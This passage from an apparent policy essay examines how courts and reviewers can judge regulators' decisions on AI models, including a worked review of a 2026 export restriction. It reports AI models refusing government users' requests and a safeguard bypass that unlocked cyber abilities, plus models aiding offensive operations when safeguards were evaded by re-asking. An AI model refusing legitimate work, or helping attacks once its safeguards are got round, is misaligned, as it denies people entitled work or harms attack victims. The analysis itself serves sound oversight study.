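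Inspectors general can also lose their jobs. On 24 January 2025, less than two weeks after the accelerated approval audit came out, President Trump dismissed the health department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the dismissals covered many departments. In September a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An auditor who reviews a president's decisions on AI models would need more protection than inspectors general have. The Government Accountability Office has some of that protection because it belongs to Congress.

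Independent auditors also need access to evidence. Neither the congressional investigators nor HHS OIG worked for the FDA, but the congressional investigators found many more meetings about Aduhelm because HHS OIG relied mainly on the agency's files. An auditor reviewing the June 2026 restrictions would need security clearance, the officials' messages and call records, and the developers' own test results.

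Expertise is another limit. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had a mandate to consider whether the 737 MAX was suitable for maintenance, but it had no maintenance experts and reached no conclusion on that question. Many people who can judge a test of a frontier model work for the company that built it, for a competitor or for the government unit that ran the test. An audit body could borrow specialists from foreign institutes or universities, as the FAA's review team did from foreign regulators, and publish their past employers and financial interests. It would also have to let them rerun the tests, because they could not tell from a written summary whether the original testers missed something.

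## What regulators learn from court rulings

An agency has to obey a court ruling, though it can reject an auditor's recommendation. Judges can cancel a licensing decision or order officials to make it again, and they usually publish their reasons, so officials not involved in the case can learn from it. But judges mostly decide whether a regulator acted lawfully, so a ruling usually doesn't show whether the decision was right, whether the regulator won or lost.

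### What judges examine

A court that reviews a regulator usually asks some or all of these questions:

- Did the law give the regulator the power to make this decision?
- Did officials follow the required procedure, such as telling the company their objections and letting it reply?
- Did they explain the decision, and were the reasons they gave the real ones?
- Could a reasonable official have reached this conclusion from the evidence in the record?

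When judges ask about a regulator's reasons and evidence, they are conducting a form of process review. They seldom ask whether the decision was correct, because the legislature gave that job to the regulator and judges lack its expertise. They do ask this in a few areas, such as EU competition law, where judges can replace a fine set by the European Commission with their own figure.

In the United States, a court normally judges an agency's decision only on the reasons the agency relied on when it made the decision. The Supreme Court established this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), when it refused to uphold a Securities and Exchange Commission order on grounds the agency had not used. The agency then reached the same result with a new justification, and the Court upheld it in 1947. The rule gives officials a strong reason to keep good records of their decisions. A regulator that loses in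 court may also have made a sound decision but explained it badly.

Officials can also write down reasons that are not their real ones. Just Security cites the Supreme Court's 2019 ruling on a question the Commerce Secretary wanted to add to the census. He said the question would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, but the Court found that this explanation did not match how he had made the decision. The challengers could show the mismatch partly because the trial judge had let them gather evidence from outside the official file.

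### Annulment, return and damages

Annulment cancels a decision. If a court annuls a refusal, the regulator normally has to decide the application again and may refuse it again. US courts can also return a decision to the agency for a better explanation and leave it in force in the meantime.

Damages compensate the applicant for its loss and are much harder to win. In EU law, the applicant has to show a sufficiently serious breach, an actual loss and a direct causal link between them. US law generally protects the federal government from damages claims over policy judgements that officials had discretion to make.

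A developer would gain little from a late annulment. If a court annuls a license refusal after a year, the developer gets a new decision on a model that competitors have probably overtaken. A court order suspending the refusal within weeks would help more, but the judge would have to grant it before fully examining the evidence.

### The EU merger judgments of 2002

Between June and October 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) annulled three of the Commission's merger prohibitions, the first it had ever overturned.

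The first case concerned the Commission's decision in September 1999 to stop Airtours, a British tour operator, from buying its competitor First Choice. The merger would have left three large operators with about 80% of British short-haul package holidays. The Commission feared that the three would each offer fewer holidays, without any explicit agreement, and that prices would rise. It did not claim that the merged firm would dominate the market alone.

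The court held that this prediction required evidence that each operator could see what the others were doing, that each had reason to fear retaliation if it offered more holidays, and that smaller operators and customers could not undermine the arrangement. The judges found the Commission's evidence inadequate on all three points. They even found that officials had misread a one-page extract from a market study they cited on demand growth.

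In the second case, the Commission had prohibited a merger between two French makers of electrical equipment, Schneider and Legrand. The court found that the Commission had overestimated the effects outside France by inferring conditions in national markets from Europe-wide ones. The judges accepted that the merger would harm competition in the French markets, but they annulled that part of the decision too because of a procedural mistake. The Commission's formal statement of objections had not clearly explained its concern that Schneider's strength in switchboard components would reinforce Legrand's in sockets and switches. Schneider therefore had no proper chance to answer the objection or offer a remedy.

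The third case concerned Tetra Laval, the dominant maker of drinks cartons, and Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission predicted that Tetra would use its power over carton customers to sell them Sidel's machines, for example by offering discounts to those who bought both. The court accepted that this could happen but found too little evidence that it would. It also criticised the Commission for disregarding Tetra's promises about its future conduct.

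The Commission appealed against the Tetra judgment and lost in 2005. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, said that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything needed to assess a complex situation, and whether it supports the conclusion. It added that good evidence is especially important when the predicted harm depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect. Predictions about the misuse of AI models usually depend on such a chain, because an attacker has to get access, bypass the safeguards, produce a working attack and find a victim without defenses against it.

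The annulments differ in how strongly they suggest that the original refusal was wrong. In January 2003 the Commission cleared the Tetra merger after the company promised to license a new bottle-making technology, so conditional approval had probably been the better choice from the start. The Commission also reopened the Schneider case and again had serious doubts about the merger's effects on the French markets. That refusal may have been correct, but Schneider sold Legrand before the new review finished. Airtours' bid had lapsed in 1999, so nobody can observe what that merger would have done.

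Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion in damages. In 2007 the Court of First Instance ruled that the unclear objection was a breach serious enough to justify damages, and ordered compensation for part of Schneider's loss on the sale of Legrand. Two years later the Court of Justice removed the compensation for the sale because it saw no direct link between the breach and the sale, whose timing Schneider had chosen. Schneider could recover only its costs of taking part in the reopened review, which the court set at €50,000 in 2010. Airtours, by then called MyTravel, claimed over £500 million and got nothing because the Court of First Instance did not consider the Commission's errors serious enough.

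The amount of damages is a poor measure of how bad a decision was. The Airtours decision had more analytical mistakes than the French part of the Schneider decision, but only Schneider received damages.

### The Commission's response

After the Airtours judgment, the Commission set up a working group of competition officials and lawyers to consider whether to appeal and what the judgment meant for its merger reviews. The group reported to the competition commissioner on 25 July 2002, seven weeks after the ruling, and the Commission did not appeal. An AI authority would need this kind of ex post review. MyTravel later asked for the report and had to go to court over it. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had not adequately justified keeping it secret.

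The main reforms followed over the next two years. The Commission appointed a chief competition economist in 2003, with a team of about ten specialists. Experienced officials from outside the case team began to examine draft decisions in major cases. In 2004, the Commission published new guidelines for mergers between competitors, which included the court's three conditions from Airtours. A new merger regulation took effect on 1 May 2004 and gave officials more time to consider remedies.

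The regulation also broadened the legal test. Previously, the Commission could block a merger only if it would create or strengthen a dominant position. Under the new test, it can block any merger that would significantly impede effective competition, including one that would raise prices without making any firm dominant and without the kind of tacit coordination alleged in Airtours. After a series of defeats, the Commission therefore had broader legal powers and better checks on its own work.

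The judgments did not cause all of these changes. The Commission had published proposals for reform in December 2001, before any of the rulings, and American officials had criticised its prohibition of the merger between General Electric and Honeywell that summer. The defeats probably influenced the internal checks most, because those checks addressed weaknesses the court had identified.

In *An Empirical Assessment of the 2004 EU Merger Policy Reform*, Duso, Gugler and Szücs (2013) tested whether the European Commission's merger decisions improved after the reform. They studied more than 300 mergers from 1990 to 2007, using share prices to gauge investors' assessment of each merger independently of the Commission's. They compared the periods before and after the reform on four measures: how predictable decisions were, how often they conflicted with investors' assessment, how well the Commission's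 interventions removed the expected gains from harmful mergers, and how well the policy deterred such mergers. They concluded that the reform was only a modest improvement.

The sample covers less than four years of decisions under the new rules, and investors can misjudge mergers for the reasons given earlier. Even with a perfect measure, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the economists from that of the new legal test, because both arrived within a year. Still, the result is a useful warning that regulators can respond conscientiously to a defeat and fix the faults the judges found without making much better decisions overall.

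### Which decisions reach a court

By the end of 2001, companies had notified the Commission of roughly 1,900 mergers, and it had prohibited 18, or about 1%. The three famous judgments all concerned prohibited mergers, so they provided almost no evidence about whether the Commission was right to clear the rest.

Companies whose applications fail have money at stake, lawyers and detailed knowledge of the case. People exposed to the risk of an approved product often don't know about the decision, and the law may not let them challenge it. In 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a private storage site for spent nuclear fuel in west Texas. The state of Texas and a local landowner sued, but the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025 that only parties to the licensing proceeding could do so. The NRC had rejected the landowner's request to become a party, and Texas had only sent comments.

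Competitors sometimes challenge an approval. In 2006, Impala, an association of independent record labels, persuaded the Court of First Instance to annul the European Commission's clearance of a merger between the music businesses of Sony and Bertelsmann. The Commission reinvestigated and cleared the merger again, and in 2008 the Court of Justice overturned the annulment. Impala's members had enough at stake to fund a case that lasted four years. Patients at a hospital that might suffer an AI-assisted attack have no such association. If the attack happens, they are more likely to sue the hospital or the developer than the authority that approved the model, and the judge would not rule on the approval.

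This imbalance helps a reviewer in one way, because lawsuits by refused applicants are among the few sources of evidence that test refusals. Most other evidence, from disasters to near misses, exposes false approvals. But a regulator that learned only from lawsuits would mostly hear that it had been too strict.

When courts defer to a regulator, both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals can go undetected. Suppose reasonable experts put a model's chance of causing serious harm anywhere between 0.2% and 3%, and the threshold for refusal is 1%. A court that asks only whether the decision was reasonable would uphold either an approval or a refusal, although one of them must be wrong. Counting only wins and losses can also miss serious criticism in judgments that the regulator wins. In 2005, the Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's prohibition of the General Electric merger because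 some of the grounds were sound, but found that the Commission had made significant mistakes in others.

Judgments also come late. The court took almost three years to overturn the Airtours prohibition, and about a year in the other two cases, which it handled under a faster procedure. Even in a year, developers may release several generations of AI models, so a ruling on the quality of a particular cybersecurity test may come after everyone has stopped using it. Lessons about hearings and evidence will last.

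Fear of losing in court can change what a regulator does. The Commission prohibited five mergers in 2001 and only two in the next six years, although companies notified a record number in 2007. Better analysis, more use of conditions, and companies avoiding risky deals may explain some of the drop. Officials may also have cleared mergers they would once have blocked.

A regulator can raise its success rate in court by dropping refusals that are harder to defend, so a rising rate doesn't show that its decisions have improved. Suppose a regulator is considering 20 refusals, of which ten have a 60% chance of surviving in court and ten have an 80% chance. If it issues all 20 and every applicant sues, it will win about 14 cases, or 70%. If an embarrassing defeat then leads it to issue only the ten safer refusals, it will win about eight, or 80%, but it will have given up about six refusals that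 a court would have upheld. Reviewers should therefore look at the refusals that officials considered and dropped, and at the legal advice that persuaded them to do so.

### The Legion lawsuit and export controls

No court ruled on the US restrictions of June 2026. The lawsuit that came closest was by Legion, a Californian company that builds software for lawyers. According to Business Standard, Legion's developers included Canadians working from Canada, who were among the foreign nationals covered by the Commerce Department's directive. Legion said that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm because it could never recover what it lost to competitors. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against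 its enforcement.

Anthropic had a stronger claim to injury than Legion because the directive named it. But Anthropic was negotiating with the government for the return of its models, and it responded publicly to Legion's suit by thanking the administration for working towards a solution. A developer that expects to need the same officials' approval for its next model has good reason to settle.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped its claims, as Sawicki (2026) reported for Law360 on 7 July. US courts generally do not decide disputes that have ended, except when the challenged action was short-lived and the same plaintiff is likely to face it again. Legion might have invoked this exception by arguing that 18 days was too short for a court to rule and that Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But continuing the case would have been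 expensive, and Legion could already use the model.

Legion would have faced a larger obstacle if it had continued. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, including public consultation on new rules and ordinary court review. A company therefore cannot make the standard claim that an agency's decision was arbitrary or lacked support in the record. Reviewers lose the claim most likely to make the government's evidence public.

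A company can still argue that the government violated the Constitution, for example by restricting speech or by taking away a right without fair procedure. It can also argue that officials went beyond any power Congress gave them. The criticism that answering a foreigner's prompt does not export anything would support this second argument. But in the Texas nuclear case, the Supreme Court compared such claims to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football, and limited them to cases in which an agency has acted entirely outside its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition in a statute. An arguable misreading of the word "export" might not meet that test.

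An earlier challenge to software controls also ended without settling whether they were lawful. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that requiring a license to export encryption code violated his freedom of speech. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. A government that lifts a restriction under legal pressure may well be correcting its mistake, but it also prevents a ruling that would guide later officials.

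### The D.C. Circuit and the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude

In March 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. This was a military procurement decision rather than a licensing one, because other customers could go on using the models. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) is still relevant because it shows how judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, assessed an official's prediction about the risk of an AI model.

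The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Secretary Pete Hegseth then used a power under a 2018 supply-chain security law. According to Lawfare, that power had only one publicly reported earlier use.

The law requires the head of an agency to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The agency must normally hear from the supplier first, but it can postpone this in an urgent case, and Hegseth did so. Anthropic asked the court to suspend the exclusion, and the judges refused on 8 April. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that they gave more weight to the military's control of its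 technology during an active conflict than to the financial harm to one company.

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. They held that manipulation does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

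The majority found "ample support" for Hegseth's conclusion. Anthropic admitted that it trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and the model had refused requests from government users more than once. There had also been a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas. The judges rejected the constitutional claims too. They held that the Department had promptly explained its decision and let Anthropic contest it afterwards, and that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on regulating AI.

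Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Her concern also applies to informal licensing, because the threat of exclusion gives officials another way to penalise a developer that declines a voluntary request.

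The majority had to decide whether the Department's worry was reasonable and came within the law, so the ruling does not show that Claude would have failed in a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, and that Anthropic had later resolved the problems behind the refusals. An ex post review would have to go further than the court and examine how often Claude refused legitimate tasks, how quickly Anthropic fixed this, and how the replacement models performed.

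A month earlier, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Her ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), described the government's record as "slim". The appeals court reached the opposite result partly because it was applying a different statute. The statute before Lin covers only sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the one before the appeals court refers to "any person". But the judges also disagreed about why the government had acted, which the difference in wording cannot explain.

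The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

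One requirement in the 2018 law would improve AI licensing. An official must state in writing that no lighter measure is available, and so has to consider the alternatives or at least sign a statement that a reviewer can later check. Nothing published about the June export controls shows that Lutnick made a comparable finding before he restricted Fable 5.

### Court review under the EU AI Act

A developer in the same position in Europe could ask for a much fuller review. Under the EU treaties, a company has two months to challenge a binding Commission decision addressed to it. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. In reviewing these grounds, the court can apply the tests of evidence and reasoning from the 2002 merger cases. The AI Act also gives providers of general-purpose models procedural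 rights, including a chance to be heard before a measure is taken, unless it is too urgent. EU judges can cancel, reduce or increase fines imposed under the act.

It is unclear whether a developer could directly challenge a Commission request for a restriction or recall. The act lets the Commission "request" these measures, and EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects. The courts would probably treat such a request as binding because ignoring it can lead to a fine, but they have not yet ruled on this. If they ruled that it was not binding, a developer might have to ignore the request and challenge the resulting fine.

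The judges may also accept weaker evidence for AI than they did for mergers. In September 2002, between the Airtours and Schneider judgments, the same court upheld the EU's withdrawal of permission for virginiamycin, an antibiotic in animal feed. The authorities feared it would make human infections harder to treat, although their own scientific committee did not think the evidence showed an immediate danger. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council*, the court held that the authorities could act before the science was settled, but not on a purely hypothetical risk, and only after as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed. Recalling an AI model as dangerous would raise much the same question about how much uncertainty is acceptable.

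Users of an approved model, and people exposed to it, would find it harder than its developer to bring a case. Anyone a decision is not addressed to usually has to show that it affects them directly and individually, which an ordinary customer or a possible victim of a cyberattack could rarely do. A company in Legion's position could complain to the Commission if it built its own AI system on a model whose provider had broken the rules, but this does not give it a right to overturn a recall. If the Commission makes a developer's commitments binding, the developer has little reason to sue over terms it proposed, so many conditional approvals will probably never come before a judge.

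## How to judge a past decision on an AI model

A reviewer needs evidence about a model and its effects to judge whether a decision about it was right, because court rulings seldom settle that question. Most of this evidence appears only after the decision, and some of it lasts only a few weeks.

### Retesting a released model

Officials approve a model partly on tests of what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. Repeating those tests later with better methods may show that the model was more dangerous than officials thought. A full retest first measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, then how much of that a determined user can get it to do with them on.

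Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to revise its assessment of Anthropic's Mythos Preview soon after first testing it. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for a newer version of the model on two simulated company networks. The newer version completed an attack on one network in 6 of 10 attempts, and on the other, which no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that estimates of the most advanced abilities can change without the release of a new model.

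The results also depend on when the tester stops. In April, AISI found that models kept making progress as it raised the limit to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt. AISI stops its standard skill tests at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but says this limit understates what the models can do. Attackers can afford the higher limit. A 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July.

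A small number of attempts also leaves the success rate uncertain. By the formula for a clean record, ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. An attacker with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The developer usually holds the only copies of a closed model and of the filters around it, and may change either at any time. An authority should therefore require the developer to archive the exact version that officials approved. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal one and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners. This partly explains why analysts disagreed about whether the model was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If an authority had tested only the early version before approving Mythos Preview, its approval would have covered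 a much stronger model that it had never examined.

A retest can also make officials look more careless than they were. Later testers have better software and larger budgets, and the old model may find published solutions to the tasks if it has internet access. A reviewer should run the tests twice, once with the methods available at the time of the decision and once with current ones. If only the current methods reveal a danger, the approval may have been mistaken, but officials could not have known. If the old methods reveal it too, officials could have found it. Neither result shows that anyone was harmed, and AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds on them might fail against a defended network.

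### Incidents traced to the model

To count an attack as evidence against the approval of an AI model, investigators have to establish that the attackers used that model and would have done less damage without it.

The evidence for this is scattered. The developer has the conversations, the victim has traces on its computers, and the police may have the attackers' own machines. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate bypasses and stop attacks. If a victim discovers an intrusion after two months, these records may be gone. Users of open-weight models can run them on their own computers, so the developer may have no records at all.

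Raw counts of incidents are misleading. A developer with good monitoring finds more misuse, just as it finds more near misses. A popular model will also appear in many attacks just because many people use it. If 40% of programmers use a model and it appears in 40% of attacks, the count may reflect only that attackers use it at the same rate as programmers in general.

A better measure compares attackers who used the model with similar attackers who did not. Suppose 100 groups attack hospitals with the new model and 12 succeed, while 8 of 100 similar groups succeed with older models. About four of the 12 successes, or a third, are due to the new model. This assumes that both sets are equally skilled, although the best attackers may well choose the best model. The reviewer also has to count attacks that defenders stopped with the model's help. If defenders stopped ten attacks that would otherwise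 have succeeded, the four additional successes would not make the approval a mistake.

### Marginal risk against the models of the time

To test marginal risk, reviewers give the same tasks to the approved model and to the best alternatives available when officials made the decision. The alternatives should have the same budget and tools as the approved model. Some tasks should be too hard for most of the alternatives, because otherwise all the models may get full marks and look equally dangerous.

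A reviewer who starts two years after the decision may find that developers have retired the closed models available at the time. Rival developers may have kept copies but have little reason to lend them. Open-weight models are easier to use for comparison because people keep copies of them.

Even a good comparison of abilities captures only part of the marginal risk. Suppose 200 criminal groups already use existing models, and 5% of them succeed each year, which makes ten successful attacks. A new model raises the success rate to 6% for the 50 groups that can get past its safeguards, adding half an attack a year. It is also so easy to use that 100 people who had never tried an attack now do, and 1% of them succeed, adding one more. These new attackers account for two-thirds of the marginal risk, and a comparison of test scores would miss them.

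An authority that judged every model only by its marginal risk could let the total risk grow, even though each approval would look sound on its own. If each release adds 5% to the existing risk and officials treat 5% as negligible, the risk will be about 2.7 times as high after 20 releases. A reviewer therefore also needs to compare the total risk with a fixed baseline, such as the risk from the models that were on sale when licensing began.

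### Evidence about refusals and delays

After a refusal or delay, the reviewer has to combine several kinds of indirect evidence:

| Evidence | What to measure | Who holds the data | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual release | Misuse in the following months | The developer | Changes to the model or its safeguards |
| A comparable model elsewhere | When it appeared and how people used it | Rival developers and testing institutes | Similar test scores with different risks |
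| Defensive work | Serious flaws repaired because of the delay | Software companies and their customers | Flaws that someone found but nobody repaired |
| Users' losses | Value of the model compared with the next best one | Customers and the developer | Exaggerated claims, or work that users only postponed |

A lack of trouble after a model's delayed release is weak evidence that the delay was unnecessary. Fable 5 came back with a new filter, so we can't infer much from its record since 1 July about how the old version would have done. And if defenders repaired their systems during a delay, the delay may be why there was no trouble.

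A reviewer who credits a delay with defensive work has to subtract the work that would have happened anyway. If partners with early access to a model repair 300 serious flaws in a month, and they had repaired 200 a month with an older model, early access accounts for about 100. Customers also have to install the repairs, because publishing one can show attackers where the flaw is. A delay produces no extra repairs if the defenders lose access too. The June directive took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence, although they could still use Anthropic's older models.

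Defenders may also be able to use another developer's model instead. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The better the substitute, the less a delay harms defenders.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary customers. If a job takes 10 hours with Fable 5 and 12 with Opus 4.8, the customer loses two hours when Fable 5 becomes unavailable. Researchers could still measure this difference by assigning similar jobs at random to the two models. To check Legion's claim that the shutdown threatened its existence, a reviewer would look at which work stopped, which customers left and whether they came back.

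Some losses go beyond the model's users. Investors warned that the freeze gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. They could have meant that rivals would win customers or close the gap in ability. Sales figures from before June and after August would show whether customers had switched permanently. An effect on ability is less likely because the directive did not stop Anthropic from training models. The directive may have slowed the company's research a little, since Axios reported that many of its foreign-born employees needed the restricted models for their work.

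### When a comparable model appears

A government that refuses to license a model can keep the model's abilities out of reach only until someone else releases a model that has them. The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that takes. To measure the lag, researchers take the best open-weight model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it.

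In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since January on its index of general ability. In July, AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave the most recent figure, six to seven months, on 16 October.

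| Estimate | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Individual cyber skills | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The figures do not show that the cyber lag grew between July and October, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI also gives more weight to its four-month result, since it has many more skill tests than simulated networks.

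All these estimates measure how old past closed models were when open ones matched them, so they are a poor guide to when an open model will match an unusually strong one. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. If open-weight models keep following the old trend with a lag of six to seven months, they would match it after 13 or 14 months. If Mythos Preview was the start of a faster trend, they could match it sooner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

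So a refusal might delay public access to an ability by a few months to more than a year. That could give defenders enough time to repair the most important systems, provided they have access to a strong model in the meantime.

When the comparable model does appear, a similar test score doesn't establish that it carries a similar risk:

- Safeguards differ. AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by simply asking again a few times. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped with offensive operations without resistance, The Decoder reported. Developers of closed models can block requests, ban users and withdraw the model.
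- Prices differ. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 76%. If the model lacked a necessary skill, all 71 would fail.
- Averages hide differences. Two models can both solve 70% of the tasks while only one of them solves the few that matter for a serious attack. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its score more than its usefulness to an attacker.

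An open-weight rival is therefore better evidence that a refusal was wrong than that it was right. If a rival with the same abilities, no effective safeguards and many users leads to little harm, the refused model was probably safe to release too. If the rival leads to serious harm, the refusal may still have been wrong, because the refused model's safeguards might have prevented the same harm.

### The June directive as a worked example

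The restriction of Fable 5 rested on a claim about what the model could do. According to Gold, the government said that Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and give it the capabilities of Mythos. A reviewer can test this claim because Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, so its performance shows the most that the bypass could have unlocked.

Independent testers would choose about 100 cyber tasks, including many that Mythos 5 can usually do and other public models cannot. The tasks should use software flaws that nobody has published. The testers would then run four kinds of model with equal budgets:

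- Mythos 5
- Fable 5 with the safeguards of 9 June and no bypass
- the same version of Fable 5 with Amazon's technique
- the best models that the public could use on 12 June, such as GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7.

They should also have a week or two to extend the technique, because real attackers would have tried to. The result is the share of Mythos 5's advantage that the bypass opened:

share = (F − B) / (M − B).

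F is the success rate of Fable 5 with the bypass, M that of Mythos 5, and B that of the best public alternative. Suppose Mythos 5 solves 60 of the 100 tasks and the best alternative solves 20. If Fable 5 with the bypass solves 52, the bypass gave users 80% of Mythos 5's advantage over the best alternative, and the government's claim was largely right. If it solves 24, the share is only 10%, and the four-task difference could easily be due to chance. Testing Fable 5 without the bypass shows how much of any gain was already available to everyone.

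Anthropic says the technique reached only a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that its filters block as a precaution. The tests it published on 30 June can't settle this because they covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were too easy. The proposed test would check the claim directly.

A reviewer could also use the proposal for rating bypasses that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a technique on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic described Amazon's technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Something so simple would probably be easy to find and repeat. The case against the directive therefore depends on how little the technique added beyond existing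 tools, and a reviewer should not accept the developer's own score for that.

The benefits of the withdrawal depend on what attackers would have done between 12 June and the earliest date Anthropic could have blocked the technique. Anthropic's records from 9 to 12 June might show whether anyone was already using it, if the company kept them for longer than 30 days. The government may have intelligence about foreign attackers. A reviewer would also need to know when the new filter first worked, because every later day of the shutdown needs another justification.

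On the cost side, the reviewer would add up customers' losses compared with the next best model, the interrupted defensive work, the disruption to Anthropic's research and the harmless requests that the new filter blocks. Write L for this total, D for the damage from a serious attack and q for the amount by which the withdrawal reduced the chance of one. The withdrawal was worthwhile if

q × D > L.

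If the withdrawal cost $300 million and an attack would have cost $10 billion, the withdrawal had to reduce the chance of an attack by more than three percentage points to be worth it. If most customers managed well with Opus 4.8 and the true cost was $50 million, a reduction of more than half a point would have been enough. These amounts are invented, but they show why a list of angry customers isn't enough to judge the decision. A reviewer should also compare the withdrawal with lighter measures in the same way.

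| Findings | Judgement on the restriction of Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| The bypass opened much of Mythos 5's advantage, attackers could have used it within days, no lighter measure would have worked as well, and the likely harm exceeded the cost | Justified |
| Even after testers extended it, the bypass added little to what public models could do | Mistaken |
| The bypass was dangerous, but Anthropic could have blocked it within a day or two while the model stayed online | Mistaken, because a lighter measure would have been enough |
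| The old safeguards no longer exist, the test result is too imprecise, or reasonable values of q fall on both sides of the break-even point | Undecidable |

Mythos 5 needs a separate judgement. Its partners were supposed to have access to its full cyber abilities, so a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. To justify restricting Mythos 5 as well, the government would need other evidence, for example that a partner was likely to give others access.

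The officials' decision may also have been reasonable even if it was wrong, because a large and technically competent company had warned them. But someone with Amazon's prompts could probably have tried them on GPT-5.5 within hours. If nobody did, a reviewer could criticise the process even if later tests confirmed the danger.

There is still not enough public evidence to judge the directive. Nobody has published results for the harder tasks, an independent estimate of the costs, or the government's estimate of the chance of an attack.

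### Scoring officials' forecasts

Officials who restrict a model are making forecasts, even if they don't write them down. When they do, a reviewer can score them. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)².

Here n is the number of forecasts, p is each forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

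For example, an official might record three forecasts in a decision file:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival releases a model with similar test scores within six months | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
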